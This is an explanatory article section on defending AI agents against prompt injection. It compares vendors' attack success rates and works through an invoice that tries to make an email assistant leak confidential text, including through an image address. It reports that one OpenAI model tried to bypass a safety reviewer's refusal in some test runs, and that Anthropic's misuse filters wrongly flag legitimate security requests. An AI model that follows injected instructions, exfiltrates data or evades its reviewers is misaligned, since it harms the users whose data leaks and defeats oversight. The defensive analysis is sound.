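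Safeguards of the same general kind can differ widely in effectiveness. In an earlier Anthropic browser test that gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment, Claude Opus 4.5 followed 8.0% of attacks without safeguards. The original safeguards lowered this to 7.6%, and improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

A model's resistance to attack depends on the setting as well as the safeguards. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the breach rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

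Newer models have kept or extended the gains. The summary in Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test reported, though Anthropic adds a warning about malicious instructions. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), the small model Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models in the adaptive coding and computer-use tests. It did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, where most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use.

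### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also combines training with safeguards outside the model. In December 2025, after its internal testers found a new class of prompt injection, it gave the agent in its Atlas browser a newly trained model and stronger safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

Much of the training uses GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI built to attack its other models. When OpenAI tested GPT-Red in a recreated contest, it found a working injection against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that indirect attacks from GPT-Red's test set succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Since OpenAI also trains its models against this kind of attacker, they may do worse against a different one. As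 TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out, such percentages measure how often attacks succeed in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, using 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. The estimated chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gives no matching result for Astra without safeguards, so these figures don't separate the model's own resistance from the effect of the safeguards.

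The 8.5% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 within 15 attempts on a benchmark of the same name, because Anthropic used a smaller set of 1,130 attacks and ran Opus 5 without added safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0% in Anthropic's results and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The order of models can also change between tests. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna followed fewer of OpenAI's own indirect attacks than Sol did (2.94% against 3.77%), but in the results that Anthropic published, attackers breached Luna 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts, more than twice the rate for Sol.

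OpenAI has also measured the effect of a confirmation policy, instructions that tell the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. The test used ambiguous requests and confusing permissions instead of injections. With the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 18.8% to 8.0%, while Astra's fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%. The policy apparently adds less to Astra because Astra already avoids most of the mistakes it prevents in Sol. It made no real difference to Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% before and 4.5% after. The policy also depends on the model following it, unlike a confirmation screen that ordinary code enforces.

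OpenAI's coding agent uses a second model, Auto-review, to check certain commands that run outside the sandbox. Such a check must also withstand the agent's own attempts to bypass it. After Auto-review had refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of test runs, mostly by repeating a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a setup that testers had deliberately misconfigured. Astra made no such attempts, though the test didn't include hostile text encouraging it to.

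Google's published figures are less useful for comparison. VentureBeat reports that Google claims better resistance to injection in Gemini 3's model card but gives no absolute rates. Anthropic's chart of Gray Swan results includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, but contestants attacked that model directly when creating the attacks, so Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't comparable with the others.

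### What the layers cost

These companies publish much more about the attacks they stop than about the harmless work they interrupt. Anthropic's injection results report successful attacks but not how many harmless tasks the probes or auto mode stopped. That number could be large, as it was when Chen and colleagues used their detector to protect a browser agent.

Anthropic is more open about the drawbacks of its misuse filters. For Opus 5.5, it has temporarily set its safeguards against cyberattack requests more strictly than it would like while it works to reduce false positives. Until then, the safeguards will wrongly flag some legitimate requests from security staff.

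OpenAI monitors every use of Astra in which the model calls tools, to catch misbehavior by the model itself. It describes the computing power this takes as "significant" but gives no figure. A small classifier needs much less, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers showed for jailbreaks. The delay it adds depends mainly on whether the developer runs the checks one after another or in parallel. At the 92.4 milliseconds that Meta reports for the larger Prompt Guard 2, scanning 30 short emails one after another would take about 2.8 seconds, and scanning them in parallel would take much less.

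Asking users for consent takes their time. An employee who approves every message sends the assistant's replies only a little faster than they could write and send their own. Microsoft acknowledges this trade-off in general terms, and OpenAI doesn't report how often the confirmation policy made its agents stop and ask.

### The invoice and the whole stack

In the inbox example, the employee asks for a summary, and an invoice contains hidden instructions for the assistant to send a confidential message to an outside address.

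If every layer works, the application extracts all the text of the invoice, including the part the mail program doesn't display, and the classifier flags it. The application holds the invoice back and alerts the security staff. It marks the other emails as untrusted and passes them to the model, along with tools that can read mail but not send it. The model writes the summary, and ordinary code sanitises it and removes external images before the browser displays it. The application tells the employee that it held one message back. It should also quote the flagged passage, because an employee who opens the invoice in the mail program would see only an ordinary bill and might dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

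Now suppose the attacker has tested drafts on a copy of the classifier and sends one that passes:

| Layer | What happens | Is the result certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | It passes the invoice | No |
| Spotlighting and the model's training | The model probably ignores the instructions, but this time it follows them | No |
| Limits on data | The model searches for the confidential message and finds it, unless a label keeps it out of reach | Only for correctly labelled messages |
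| Tool permissions | Code refuses the attempt to send mail, because a summary doesn't need it | Yes |
| Output filter | Code removes an image whose address contains the confidential text | Only if the filter recognises every form of link and image |
| Employee | The employee reads the summary and may believe a false statement in it | No |

The tool permissions limit the damage most. By the time the model tries to send the message, the attacker has already got past the classifier and the model's training, and the confidential text is in the model's context. The permissions still prevent the model from emailing the text, whatever instructions the invoice contains. The output filter matters because the attacker's obvious second choice is to have the model put the text in an image address.

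The harm from an attack depends heavily on the assistant's permissions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose attackers send 1,000 such invoices and the model follows 2% of those that reach it. If the assistant can send mail freely and the classifier misses 10% of the invoices, two confidential messages leave the company. If the attackers adapt and the classifier misses 90%, 18 messages leave. If the assistant has no tool for sending mail, none leave by email in either case.

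The injection can still put a false statement in the summary, for instance that the finance department has approved the invoice, and the employee may then pay it by hand.

If the employee says "Deal with my inbox" instead, the assistant needs the tool for sending mail, so the application has to rely on a rule about recipients. The outside address isn't in the company's address book, so code holds the message and asks the employee to confirm it. An employee who has already approved 20 replies that morning might approve this one without checking it.

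The wording of the user's request therefore determines whether the last check is a rule or a person who may be tired. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions instead of broad access. In the invoice example, following that advice is probably more useful than adding a second classifier, because a request to "summarise my inbox" lets the application remove the tool the attacker needs.
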